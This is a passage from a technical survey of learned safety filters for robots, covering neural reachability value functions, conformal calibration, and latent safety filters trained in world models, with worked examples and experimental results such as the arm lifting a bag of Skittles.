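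A robot can check some of these assumptions during operation by comparing its motion with the model's prediction, as the quadrotor did when the fan came on. Detection errors are harder to notice. Suppose a lidar beam passes through a closed glass door and the scan shows an open doorway. The method of Bajcsy and colleagues marks the space beyond as free, and the network of Lin and colleagues receives a scan that shows no door. The eyes-closed controller does not take over because no fault has been reported. A measurement-robust barrier function may have a valid bound on the robot's position, but enlarging that bound does not add the missing door to the failure set.

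## Neural value functions in place of grids, from 2019

Lin and colleagues trained their network on lidar scans to copy values from grids, so the robot's own state had to be small enough for a grid. Larger systems have no grid values to copy, so two methods, published in 2019 and 2020, instead train a network by checking its output against the equation that the value function must satisfy. One puts the equation in discrete time and solves it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. The other works with the variational inequality directly.

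### An equation that trial and error can solve

In discrete time, and without a disturbance for now, dynamic programming gives

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state. One could guess the values, compute the right side, take the result as the next guess and repeat. But this can get stuck. For a parked robot with a margin of 1, whose next state is the same as its current one, the equation reads $V=\min\{1,V\}$. Every number up to 1 satisfies it, so if the first guess is −5, the answer stays at −5.

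Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with the discounted safety Bellman equation:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,l(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the episode ends, only the current margin counts. For the parked robot, the only solution is now $V=1$.

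The discount makes the update a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $e$ at every state. Their maxima over $u$ also differ by at most $e$, because changing each number in a list by at most $e$ changes the largest by at most $e$. Taking the minimum with $l(x)$ does not increase this difference, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces it to at most $\gamma e$. If one guess is the true solution, the update leaves it unchanged, so each pass multiplies the other guess's error by at most $\gamma$, whatever the starting point. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error falls below 1 percent of its initial size within 44 passes, and with $\gamma=0.99$ within 459.

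Reinforcement learning applies this update to sampled states instead of all of them. The learner records transitions, each consisting of a state $x$, an action $u$ and the next state $x'$, and moves its estimate $Q(x,u)$ toward the target

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,l(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_{u'}Q(x',u')\Big\}.$$

A second network, the actor, learns which action maximises $Q$ and is later the fallback policy. Training requires a simulator and a margin function, but not equations of motion or a grid.

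### What the discount does to doomed states

Imagine a chain of states that leads to an unavoidable failure. Every state before the failure has a margin of 1, and the failure itself has a margin and a value of −1. If $V_n$ is the discounted value $n$ steps before the failure, the equation gives

$$V_n=(1-\gamma)+\gamma V_{n-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_n=1-2\gamma^n.$$

The true value is −1 at every state in the chain. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted value is −0.06 six steps before the failure and 0.04 seven steps before it, so a filter with a threshold of zero classifies a state as safe even where failure in seven steps is unavoidable. If the controller updates ten times a second, the filter makes this error at states 0.7 seconds or more before the crash. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error begins at 69 steps.

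The error can be worse when the present margin is large and the eventual failure is small. At 20 metres per second and 39 metres from the wall, the braking car stops one metre past the wall's surface, so its true value is −1. The table gives its discounted value at ten updates a second, assuming the simulation lets the car run into the wall and stay there.

| $\gamma$ | Steps before failure at which the chain first looks safe | Discounted value of the doomed car |
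|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 25 m |
| 0.99 | 69 | 4 m |
| 0.999 | 693 | −0.5 m |

The car needs only 40 steps to stop, yet even with $\gamma=0.99$ its discounted value labels it safe, because that value averages the large margins at the start with the small negative one at the end. Discounting can only raise the value, since it mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the minimum. It can therefore make an unsafe state look safe, but not the reverse.

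The usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ toward 1 during training. The solution then approaches the true value, but the contraction weakens. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate parameters for stability and accuracy. Its method takes the worst margin over a random number $n$ of recorded steps, and includes the network's estimate for what follows only with probability $\delta^n$. The update contracts as long as $\delta<1$. Accuracy depends on another parameter, $\lambda$, which sets the average number of steps to $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 at $\lambda=0.99$. A 100-step stretch that starts 50 steps before a failure includes the failure, so the failure's effect on the value doesn't have to travel back one step per update.

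Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated and real humanoid robots, including one with 37 degrees of freedom, and reported more accurate boundaries and margins than with one-step updates. Their value function describes a given walking policy, so an unsafe value means the robot will fall under that policy, although it might not under a better one.

Other researchers have changed the equation itself. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 discount as ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that contracts without losing the meaning of the sign. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use

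$$V(x)=\min\Big\{l(x),\ \gamma\max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

In the chain this gives $V_n=-\gamma^n$, which is negative however far away the failure is. But the only solution for the parked robot is $V=0$, as it is for every state that can stay safe forever. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai count a state as safe only if its value is positive, which would exclude these states. Counting zero as safe fixes this, but then a small error in a learned value can change whether a state counts as safe. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of a doomed state fifty steps before failure is only 0.005 below that of a safe one.

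The idea works better when the system also has to reach a target. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) multiply both the margin and a measure of success by $\gamma^t$ at step $t$. Success comes after a finite number of steps, so the factor shrinks the score but can't make it zero. The sign is therefore exact for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, although late successes score close to zero.

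### DeepReach

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, keep continuous time and train a network $V_\theta(x,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, on the variational inequality. At randomly chosen states and times, the program computes the network's derivatives, puts them into the inequality and measures how far the result is from zero. This error is the residual. Training reduces the loss

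$$\big|V_\theta(x,T)-l(x)\big|\;+\;w\,\Big|\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t}+H(x,\nabla V_\theta),\ \ l(x)-V_\theta(x,t)\Big\}\Big|,$$

where $w$ is a weight and the first term applies only at the final time. Without that term, the network could learn a constant lower than every margin. A constant has no slope, so it satisfies the inequality everywhere. Training therefore starts at the final time, where the correct value is $l$, and gradually includes earlier times.

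Because the loss contains derivatives, the network needs accurate slopes as well as accurate values. Many networks use piecewise linear units, whose slope is constant on each piece, but Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions. On Air3D, the pursuit game with a known solution, their network had a mean squared error of $1.9\times10^{-4}$, about a tenth of the error with other common units. The learned tube had a volume error of 0.43 percent, and training took 16 hours on one graphics processor.

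Bansal and Tomlin then posed the same game with all six variables of the two vehicles instead of the three relative ones. This version is far too large for a grid, but DeepReach trained in 17 hours and had an error of $2.1\times10^{-4}$. Its network has three layers of 512 units and fewer than a million weights. These only have to represent the shape of the value function, which is no more complicated in the larger game. The number of variables a method handles is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem it can solve. They don't expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general.

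A game with one pursuer and two evaders, which has nine variables, shows why larger problems are worth solving. Engineers had approximated such games by computing a tube for each pair of vehicles and combining the tubes. This approximation misses states from which the pursuer can drive the two evaders into each other. DeepReach found such states, and in a simulation from one of them the evaders collided despite playing their best learned strategies. They escaped when they started just outside the learned tube. These results support the learned tube, but no grid solution existed for checking all of it.

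Most later versions give the network more help. Paudel and Borquez describe one that builds the final condition into the network's form, so training can't violate it. They also describe others that add examples from model predictive control, which searches for good actions by simulating the next few seconds. DeepReach uses the Hamiltonian at every sample. A short formula gives the Hamiltonian if the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, as in Air3D. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends the method to systems that require a numerical search at each sample, and shows how to train the network without differentiating through that search.

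### Training against an opponent

Reinforcement learning has no Hamiltonian to supply the worst disturbance, so a third network has to learn it. Li and colleagues alternate between updating the control network to raise $Q$, updating the disturbance network to lower it, and fitting $Q$ to the Bellman equation. ISAACS also trains a safety-preserving policy against a learned adversary. This makes the policy more robust, but only against disturbances the adversary has discovered. If the most dangerous gusts come from the left and the adversary has learned to use only gusts from the right, the value will be too high and the policy will be unprepared for the worst gusts.

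Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* that errors can also build up over a long horizon, because the controller and the adversary adapt to each other and both depend on a value that is itself changing. When the inputs enter the dynamics linearly, the best control and the worst disturbance are normally at the limits of their ranges. The method therefore simulates one step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit of each input, and compares the values of the two next states. With two controls and one disturbance, this takes six evaluations. Both policies then learn by imitation, using the results as labelled examples.

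Feng and colleagues also split the time horizon into windows and train backward from the last one. They correct each window's values against simulated runs, penalizing errors more heavily when the network predicted safety but the run failed. They then freeze that window and move to the preceding one.

The paper reports tests on problems with up to 80 state variables, with accurate values and more stable training than with DeepReach's successors or ISAACS. In the 80-variable benchmark, the system must reach a target rather than avoid failure. In a racing task, the network received more than 16,000 numbers describing the surroundings as seen from the car. The resulting filter worked on tracks it had not been trained on and on a physical remote-controlled car.

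### A wrong sign and an imperfect policy

The proof that the safety-preserving policy works requires the variational inequality to hold at every state along the trajectory. Training makes the residual small only on average over samples, which is a weaker condition. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult. In reinforcement learning, too, the contraction argument relies on an exact update at every state. Li and colleagues note that training often settles on a poor solution even though the remaining Bellman error is close to zero.

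The learned value may be positive at a state from which failure is unavoidable, or avoidable only with a better policy than the one the network learned. In either case, the filter relies on a fallback that doesn't work. In a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, Li and colleagues started runs from states that their network had classified as safe and able to reach the target, and about 89 percent of the runs succeeded. The disturbances were random, so worst-case disturbances might have caused more failures.

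A low error rate over the whole state space can hide a higher one on the unsafe set. Paudel and Borquez trained a network on a six-variable version of Air3D and compared it with a grid solution on a slice where the problem reduces to four variables. The two disagreed on 0.8 to 1.5 percent of the space, but most of the space was safe, and the network labelled 4 to 8.5 percent of the unsafe set as safe.

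### Conformal calibration

An engineer who can't prove that a network is accurate can still measure how often it is wrong. Suppose she draws 999 states at random. For each state $x$ she records the network's value $V_\theta(x)$, then runs the learned fallback policy in a simulator and records the smallest margin $J(x)$ that occurs. The score

$$s(x)=V_\theta(x)-J(x)$$

measures how far the network was too optimistic.

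Now she draws one more state in the same way as the other 999, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, apart from ties. It therefore has a 1 percent chance of being one of the ten highest. Let $q$ be the tenth-highest of the 999 recorded scores. The new score can exceed $q$ only if it is among the ten highest of all 1,000, so this happens at most 1 percent of the time. In general, for $n$ recorded scores and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the lowest.

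The filter then trusts the fallback only where $V_\theta(x)>q$. If the score is at most $q$, it follows that

$$J(x)=V_\theta(x)-s(x)>0,$$

so the policy succeeds. The chance that a random state passes the test and still leads to failure is at most 1 percent. The argument makes no assumption about the network or the dynamics, and the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of variables. This is why it suits systems that no grid can cover.

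The 1 percent is a share of all the states she might draw, including those that fail the test. If only 5 percent of states pass, up to a fifth of these could lead to failure without exceeding the bound. She can avoid this by drawing the calibration states only from those the network labels safe. The percentage is also an average over all the calibration samples she might have drawn, and an unlucky sample gives a threshold that is too low.

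Scenario optimisation bounds this second risk separately. The engineer draws $N$ states, runs the policy from each, and sets the threshold to the highest learned value among the states that led to failure. The threshold is too low if more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all states lie above it and still lead to failure. The probability of drawing a sample that gives such a threshold is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $N=13{,}809$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is less than one in a million. However, a single failure with a high learned value raises the threshold and so shrinks the safe set. The engineer can keep a larger safe set by allowing a few sampled failures above the threshold, but she then needs more samples for the same assurance.

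Albert Lin and Somil Bansal developed checks of this kind for DeepReach in papers from 2023 and 2024, using scenario optimisation and the calibration method, which is more commonly called conformal prediction. Li and colleagues describe the resulting guarantees as probabilistic.

Such a guarantee does not establish that any particular state is safe. It also depends on where the engineer draws samples. A task policy that repeatedly approaches the edge of the safe set visits the states where the value function's sign is most likely to be wrong, so it may fail much more often than estimated from a uniform sample. Disturbances weaken the check further because the simulator can try only some of them. If a learned adversary chooses the disturbances, the percentage applies only to that adversary, and a better one could still defeat the policy.

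### Certifying a learned policy

A guarantee against every allowed disturbance requires a bound on the worst case, which testing a sample of disturbances cannot provide. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) treats the learned policy as an untrusted oracle and has a supervisor check its proposals. A poor network makes the robot less capable but does not invalidate the guarantee, which depends on the supervisor's check.

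Li and colleagues check a whole neighbourhood of states at once. They run the learned policy from a state without disturbances and store the resulting actions. Then they bound how far the true trajectory can drift from this run if the starting state is off by up to $\varepsilon_x$ and each disturbance is at most $\varepsilon_d$ in size. If one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L_x$, and a disturbance can move the next state by at most $L_d$ times its size, the drift after $t$ steps is at most

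$$\Delta_t=L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x+\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}L_x^k\,L_d\,\varepsilon_d.$$

Every state in the neighbourhood is safe if the nominal run keeps enough margin to absorb this drift until it reaches the target, and arrives far enough inside it. For this check, the controller needs only a bound on the error in its state, rather than its exact state.

The bound grows quickly. With $L_x=1.1$, an initial error of 5 centimetres and disturbances that add at most 1 centimetre per step, the bound is about 53 centimetres after 15 steps and 2.5 metres after 30. Li and colleagues therefore also use a tighter but slower method, which searches for the worst trajectory by convex optimisation. Both methods ran ten times a second in their examples.

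Their discounted value function is easier for a network to learn because, if $\gamma L_x<1$, it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope is bounded. The undiscounted value can jump, for instance at the edge of the region from which the control can reach the target against the worst disturbance, and networks approximate such jumps poorly. However, the certificate doesn't require the learned value to be correct, because it checks only what the policy does.

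In the simulated drone race, every run that started in the certified set succeeded, compared with 89 percent of those that started in the learned set. On real drones, the runs from all 50 certified starting states succeeded, after the researchers excluded a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries or motion-capture failures. Those exclusions are reasonable for a test of the theory, since the certificate assumes a working drone and an accurate model, but such failures can also happen when a drone is in use.

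### Beliefs and images as inputs

Adding a belief to the state was hardly practical with a grid. In the six-variable version of Air3D, the three added variables describe the uncertainty in the pursuer's position, and training the network took about 1.8 hours on one graphics processor. Paudel and Borquez also extended a drone model from six variables to nine by adding uncertainty variables. An exact belief has no fixed size, so the network receives a summary of it, here an estimate and its covariance.

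Learned representations benefit more from the reinforcement-learning method. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers for which nobody has equations of motion, but the 2019 target needs only recorded transitions and a margin for each. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses this target with lists of 2,048 numbers from π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. Each list also encodes a safety constraint stated in words, such as not disturbing a particular object, so one network can judge the same scene under different constraints. The paper reports fewer violations and partial transfer to constraints not used in training.

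A grid solver requires an engineer to specify every variable and how it changes. A network can be trained on any fixed-length list of variables, and it still produces a value if the list omits the grip of the road. The calibration test can expose this omission by comparing that value with what happens in the simulator, but only if the simulator includes ice and the engineer samples icy roads at least as often as the car will meet them.

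## Safety filters computed inside learned world models, from 2025

An engineer has no suitable state variables for the robot arm with the open bag of Skittles, no accurate model of how the sweets move and no formula for the distance to a spill. Nakamura and colleagues learned all three from camera recordings. They call the result a latent safety filter because it works on the latent state, the representation that a world model learns in place of a designed state.

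### From recordings to a filter

For the bag of Skittles, a camera on the arm's wrist and another with a view of the scene took 15 images a second while the arm moved. The researchers collected 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which someone picked up the bag without a spill, and 150 in which the sweets fell out. They then labelled by hand the images that showed a spill, which only required recognising spills that had already happened. The reachability computation later determines whether a spill has become unavoidable, which is harder to judge.

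The next step is to train the world model, which has two parts. An encoder $\mathcal E$ turns the current observation $o_t$ and the model's previous prediction $\hat z_t$ into the latent state $z_t$. A transition model $p$ then predicts the next latent state from $z_t$ and the action $u_t$:

$$z_t\sim\mathcal E(\,\cdot\mid\hat z_t,o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}\sim p(\,\cdot\mid z_t,u_t).$$

The world model needs no failure labels for this training, because it learns by comparing its predictions with what the cameras recorded. In simulation, Nakamura and colleagues used a model that keeps a running summary of the past and learns by reconstructing the images. In one task its latent state had 544 numbers, so a grid with only two points per number would need about $10^{164}$ points. For the real arm they used DINO-WM, which takes a ready-made image encoder and learns only the transitions. It divides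 the view into 256 patches, describes each with 384 numbers, and predicts from the three most recent frames.

A classifier $l_\mu$ with weights $\mu$ then serves as the margin function. It should be positive for images labelled safe and negative for images labelled as failures, so training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{o\in\mathcal D_{\text{safe}}}\max\{0,\ \delta-l_\mu(\mathcal E(o))\}\;+\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{o\in\mathcal D_{\text{fail}}}\max\{0,\ \delta+l_\mu(\mathcal E(o))\},$$

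where $\mathcal D_{\text{safe}}$ and $\mathcal D_{\text{fail}}$ are the two sets of labelled images, $N_{\text{safe}}$ and $N_{\text{fail}}$ are their sizes, and $\delta$ is a positive constant. With $\delta=1$, a safe image adds 0.7 to its sum if the output is 0.3, and nothing if the output is 1.2. A failure image with an output of 0.3 adds 1.3. Without $\delta$, the classifier could reach a loss of zero by giving zero for every image.

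Reinforcement learning trains the value function and the fallback policy with the discounted safety Bellman equation, using $z$ in place of $x$. Training uses runs inside the world model, called imagined rollouts, so it never moves the robot. Each rollout starts from the encoding of a random recorded image. The current policy then chooses actions, the transition model predicts each new latent state, and the classifier computes that state's margin. In one simulated task, rollouts lasted only 25 steps because longer ones could drift to latent states unlike any in the data.

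During operation, the filter encodes the current camera images, predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to, and applies the usual least-restrictive rule to its value. Learned parts replace the classical ones:

| Classical method | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|
| Designed state | Output of the encoder |
| Equations of motion | Transition model |
| Signed distance to the failure set | Classifier trained on labelled images |
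| Worst disturbance within a bound | Average over predicted next states |
| Solution on a grid | Reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts |
| Exact state during operation | Encoding of the current images |

The change in the disturbances row weakens the guarantee. Suppose a quick pull on the bag leads to a state with value 1 nine times out of ten and to a state with value −1 otherwise. The average is 0.8, so the filter allows the pull, although in the worst case a spill is certain. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could use the worst of several sampled predictions instead. DINO-WM makes a single prediction, so the filter on the real arm doesn't account for disturbances, and its threshold is its only margin for error.

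### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

The first test was a problem that grid-based methods can also solve. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second near a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre, and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, each containing the car's heading and images of the scene. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with the car's true state and the true margin function.

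The value function learned from images had the wrong sign on 2.4 percent of states, compared with 1.9 percent for the one learned from the true state. The image-based function made fewer dangerous errors, labelling about 1.4 percent of the unsafe set as safe, compared with 5 percent for the state-based one. The image-based fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states in which the grid solution guarantees safety, and the state-based policy did so from 246. Learning from images therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when the observation contains everything that matters, as it did in this test, where the images show the car's position and the heading is supplied separately.

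In a variation, the recordings contained no right turns, and the filter labelled states unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. This error is cautious, because a manoeuvre missing from the data can only remove escape routes.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have made the task needlessly hard. In one recorded failure, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the fallen blocks only at step 28, the last step.

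The task policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled one in 18 of 50 runs. With the latent filter, this happened in 10 runs, and the arm lifted the green block safely in the other 40. Nakamura and colleagues also tried SQRL, an existing method that estimates the risk of a violation and rejects actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, blocks fell in 14 runs. With a limit of 0.05, they fell in 11, but the arm failed to finish the task in another 35. The latent filter clearly interfered less with the task than the stricter version of SQRL. Its advantage in safety is less certain with only 50 runs, and it does not guarantee safety, since blocks still fell in 20 percent of them.

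The real arm, a Franka Research 3 with seven joints, handled the open bag of Skittles. Without the filter, the sweets fell out when a person steering the arm by remote control pulled the bag's closed end up sharply. The filter blocked that upward pull. It slowed sideways movements but did not stop them, and it did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

To remove the operator's influence, the researchers also trained two task policies by imitation. The first learned from 100 careful demonstrations. The second learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations with a bag whose opening was sealed inside, so they included no spills. Each policy ran 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it. Without the filter, the second policy spilled in 11 runs, often losing about 85 percent of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 runs, losing one sweet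 in each of three and 24 percent of the contents in the fourth. The first policy lost one sweet in one run with the filter and one sweet in one run without it.

These results are impressive for a hazard that nobody had modelled, since the same filter worked for a person and for two policies. But the sample is small, and the task policies were not adversarial. The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but failed with some stiffer bags of M&M's.

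### The assumptions that moved into the data

With a learned world model, the engineer no longer has to choose the variables, write equations of motion or define a distance to failure. The classical guarantee also required the state to be complete and exactly known, and both conditions hold by construction inside the world model. The state is complete because the transition model predicts the next latent state from its current input alone, and it is exactly known because the program computed it. A perfect solution of the Bellman equation would therefore be correct for the imagined system, apart from the averaging over disturbances. Nakamura and colleagues describe the resulting assurance as the robot doing its best to avoid failure in its own representation of the world.

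Whether this carries over to the real bag depends first on whether the recordings cover what the robot might do and what might then go wrong. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the data included 150 spills. Engineers can easily spill sweets on purpose, but they can't collect data on pedestrian collisions the same way.

The labels must also be correct, so the failure has to be visible and the labeller has to notice it. If a sweet rolls behind the bag, out of view of both cameras, the labeller will mark the scene "safe" and the classifier will be trained on a wrong label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could take over the labelling.

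Finally, the latent state must encode the information that determines whether a failure can be avoided. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calls this a central assumption of safe control in latent space. Suppose two bags of sweets look identical, but in one the sweets have slid to the opening and it is too late to prevent a spill. If the encoder gives both bags the same latent state, the value function gives both the same value, which is wrong for at least one of them. A summary of earlier images might distinguish the bags, but the encoder learns to keep information that helps it predict or reconstruct images, which may not include the information needed to predict a spill.

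### Failure sets chosen at run time

Once training ends, the classifier fixes what counts as failure. A robot that must keep clutter out of one corner of a table today and another corner tomorrow would need a new classifier and a new value function. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify the failure with a picture, such as an image of small objects lying in the forbidden area. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_c$, and the margin measures how much the current latent state differs from it:

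$$l(z;z_c)=\kappa-\text{sim}\big(P(z),P(z_c)\big).$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the projector $P$ is a small network that picks out the features relevant to failure. With the threshold $\kappa$ at 0.8, a state counts as a failure if its similarity to the picture is at least 0.8.

The value function takes $z_c$ as an extra input. During training, the program draws random images from the recordings and treats each as a failure to avoid, so one network learns to handle many failure sets. Training doesn't require choosing $\kappa$ in advance, because changing $\kappa$ shifts all the values by the same amount. For example, raising every margin by 0.1 also raises the smallest margin along any trajectory by 0.1.

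Conformal calibration sets the threshold $\kappa$ using pairs of images that the user says should count as the same failure. With 999 such pairs and an error rate of 10 percent, $\kappa$ is the 100th-lowest similarity among them. A new pair of the same kind then has a similarity below $\kappa$, and so escapes detection, at most 10 percent of the time. This bound covers the recognition of failures but not errors in the learned value function.

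Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with 50 pictures of forbidden positions. The filter labelled 8.2 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1 percent for a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Its fallback policy kept the car safe from 92 percent of safe starting states, compared with 91 percent for the fixed-obstacle filter. Without the projector, the filter labelled 48 percent of unsafe states as safe, because similarity between raw latent states poorly reflects how close the car is to a forbidden position.

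When they gave the value function only the projected states, the fallback's success rate fell from 92 to 50 percent. The projector had kept the car's position, which is enough to recognise a collision, but dropped its heading, which a controller needs to foresee one. A learned state can therefore be adequate for the margin function but not for the value function.

On a real table, a robot arm with a brush swept small objects toward areas that the user had marked with a picture. When 30 recorded sweeps were replayed with the filter on, the objects came too close to the marked area in less than 2 percent of cases. Three ordinary latent filters, each trained for one area, could not handle an area that lay between two of the areas they were trained for.

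This method still uses designed variables, although in a smaller role. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on distances between car positions in the simulation and on the pixel coordinates of the objects in the sweeping task. An engineer had to know that position was the relevant variable and supply many labelled examples of it. The user can also choose pictures only of situations that occurred in the world model's training data.

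### Corrections instead of takeovers

The fallback policy cares only about safety, so it may prevent a spill by never lifting the bag. A control barrier function would adjust the task policy's action earlier and by less. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, set out to use a latent value function in this way. Write $Q(z,u)$ for the learned value after action $u$, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ for the fallback policy. The filter picks the action closest to the task policy's among those that satisfy

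$$Q(z,u)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \rho\,\big(Q(z,\pi_{\text{safe}}(z))-\epsilon\big),\qquad 0\le\rho<1.$$

The bracket on the right is the amount by which the robot's greatest possible safety exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The action must preserve at least the fraction $\rho$ of this margin.

When the braking car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, its value is 10. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0$, the filter permits a next value no lower than 9. Holding speed for a tenth of a second would lower the value to 8, so the filter applies about half the available braking.

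If an ideal classifier replaces the distance to the wall, giving 1 everywhere in front of the wall and −1 inside it, the value is 1 wherever the car can still stop and −1 everywhere else. At 50 metres, holding speed or accelerating slightly leaves the value at 1. The condition has no effect until the next step would make the crash unavoidable, and then it requires nearly full braking. With this margin, the barrier filter acts like the switching filter it was meant to improve.

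Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues relate the steepness of the value function to that of the margin. Let $L_l$ and $L_V$ be the steepest slopes of the margin and the discounted value, and let $L_f$ be the most by which one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. The discounted Bellman equation implies

$$L_V\le(1-\gamma)L_l+\gamma\max\{L_l,\ L_fL_V\}.$$

If $L_l$ is the larger term in the braces, this gives $L_V\le L_l$. Otherwise one can solve for $L_V$, provided $\gamma L_f<1$. Together the two cases give

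$$L_V\le L_l\cdot\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $L_f=1.05$, the value can be at most about 1.8 times as steep as the margin. This upper bound proves that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth barrier function. The paper concludes that a smooth margin is also necessary, but it supports that claim with examples and experiments rather than a proof. The condition $\gamma L_f<1$ is also restrictive. With $L_f=1.05$, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.952, but the discounted value is more accurate when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

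Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues use a technique from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator, to get a smooth margin from the same yes-or-no labels. One term of the loss pushes the outputs for safe and failed latent states apart. Another penalises any slope that differs from a chosen value at points on straight lines between safe and failed states. These terms constrain only the differences between outputs, so the original classifier loss is kept, with $\delta=0$, to place zero at the edge of the failure set.

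The training data causes another problem. Reinforcement learning mostly tries the fallback policy's actions, which may never include grasping the bag by the closed end. This can leave $Q$ with little training on the task policy's actions, which the filter has to judge, so the researchers took half of the imagined rollouts from the task policy. The latent dynamics also rule out the quick quadratic program that classical barrier functions use, so the filter samples thousands of actions and checks each one. It can evaluate 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds.

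In a simulation with two round obstacles, the barrier filter with the smooth margin made corrections that were on average 45 percent smaller than those of a switching filter using the same value function. With the classifier margin, the reduction was only 13 percent. These percentages somewhat overstate the smooth margin's advantage, because its switching filter made larger corrections than the classifier margin's did. The average correction by the barrier filter was 1.3 radians per second with the classifier margin and 1.1 with the smooth margin.

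The experiment with the bag of Skittles provides stronger evidence. The task policy had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag, and the researchers ran it 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

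All three filters prevented every spill, but only the one with the smooth margin helped the robot finish the job more often. Most of its stalls came from one starting position, where the corrections sometimes took the arm into situations that the task policy had never learned to handle. In a separate test, a version without the task policy's rollouts behaved erratically and spilled in 20 percent of trials.

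### Constraints in words

The filter of Tabbara and colleagues accepts rules as text, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", which are awkward to express with a picture of one undesirable outcome. Its encoder is learned, but its transitions come from a simulator rather than a world model. In two tasks, a robot arm had to place a block or wipe a table without touching the objects named in the rule. In another, the rule named the block to grasp next, while the unfiltered controller always reached for a wrong one.

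| Result over 50 scenes per task | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: collisions | 76% | 46% |
| Placing a block: success | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Three blocks: grasped only the named ones | 0% | 80% |
| Three blocks: finished the stack | 0% | 52% |

The filter's behavior depends on the wording of the rule. When the controller drove the arm toward an object in the placing task, the arm touched the object in 74 percent of runs if the rule didn't mention it and in 26 percent if the rule prohibited it. With objects the filter had not encountered in training, the figures were 60 and 52 percent, so the rule made little difference.

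It is still a weak safety mechanism, and poor vision is only part of the reason. A version that received the exact positions of all objects also collided in 46 percent of the placing runs. That version's errors must come from the learned value function, the fallback policy or the search for a safe action.

During training, Tabbara and colleagues defined failure using the simulator's geometry rather than the text. They computed the margin as the distance between the arm and the named object minus a minimum distance. They had hoped that a vision-language model could judge failures directly, and tested eleven models on 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The best overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 76 percent of the images correctly but recognised only 56 percent of the violations. Several others labelled almost everything safe. A filter trained on such labels would learn to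 treat many failures as harmless.

### Conversations as controlled systems

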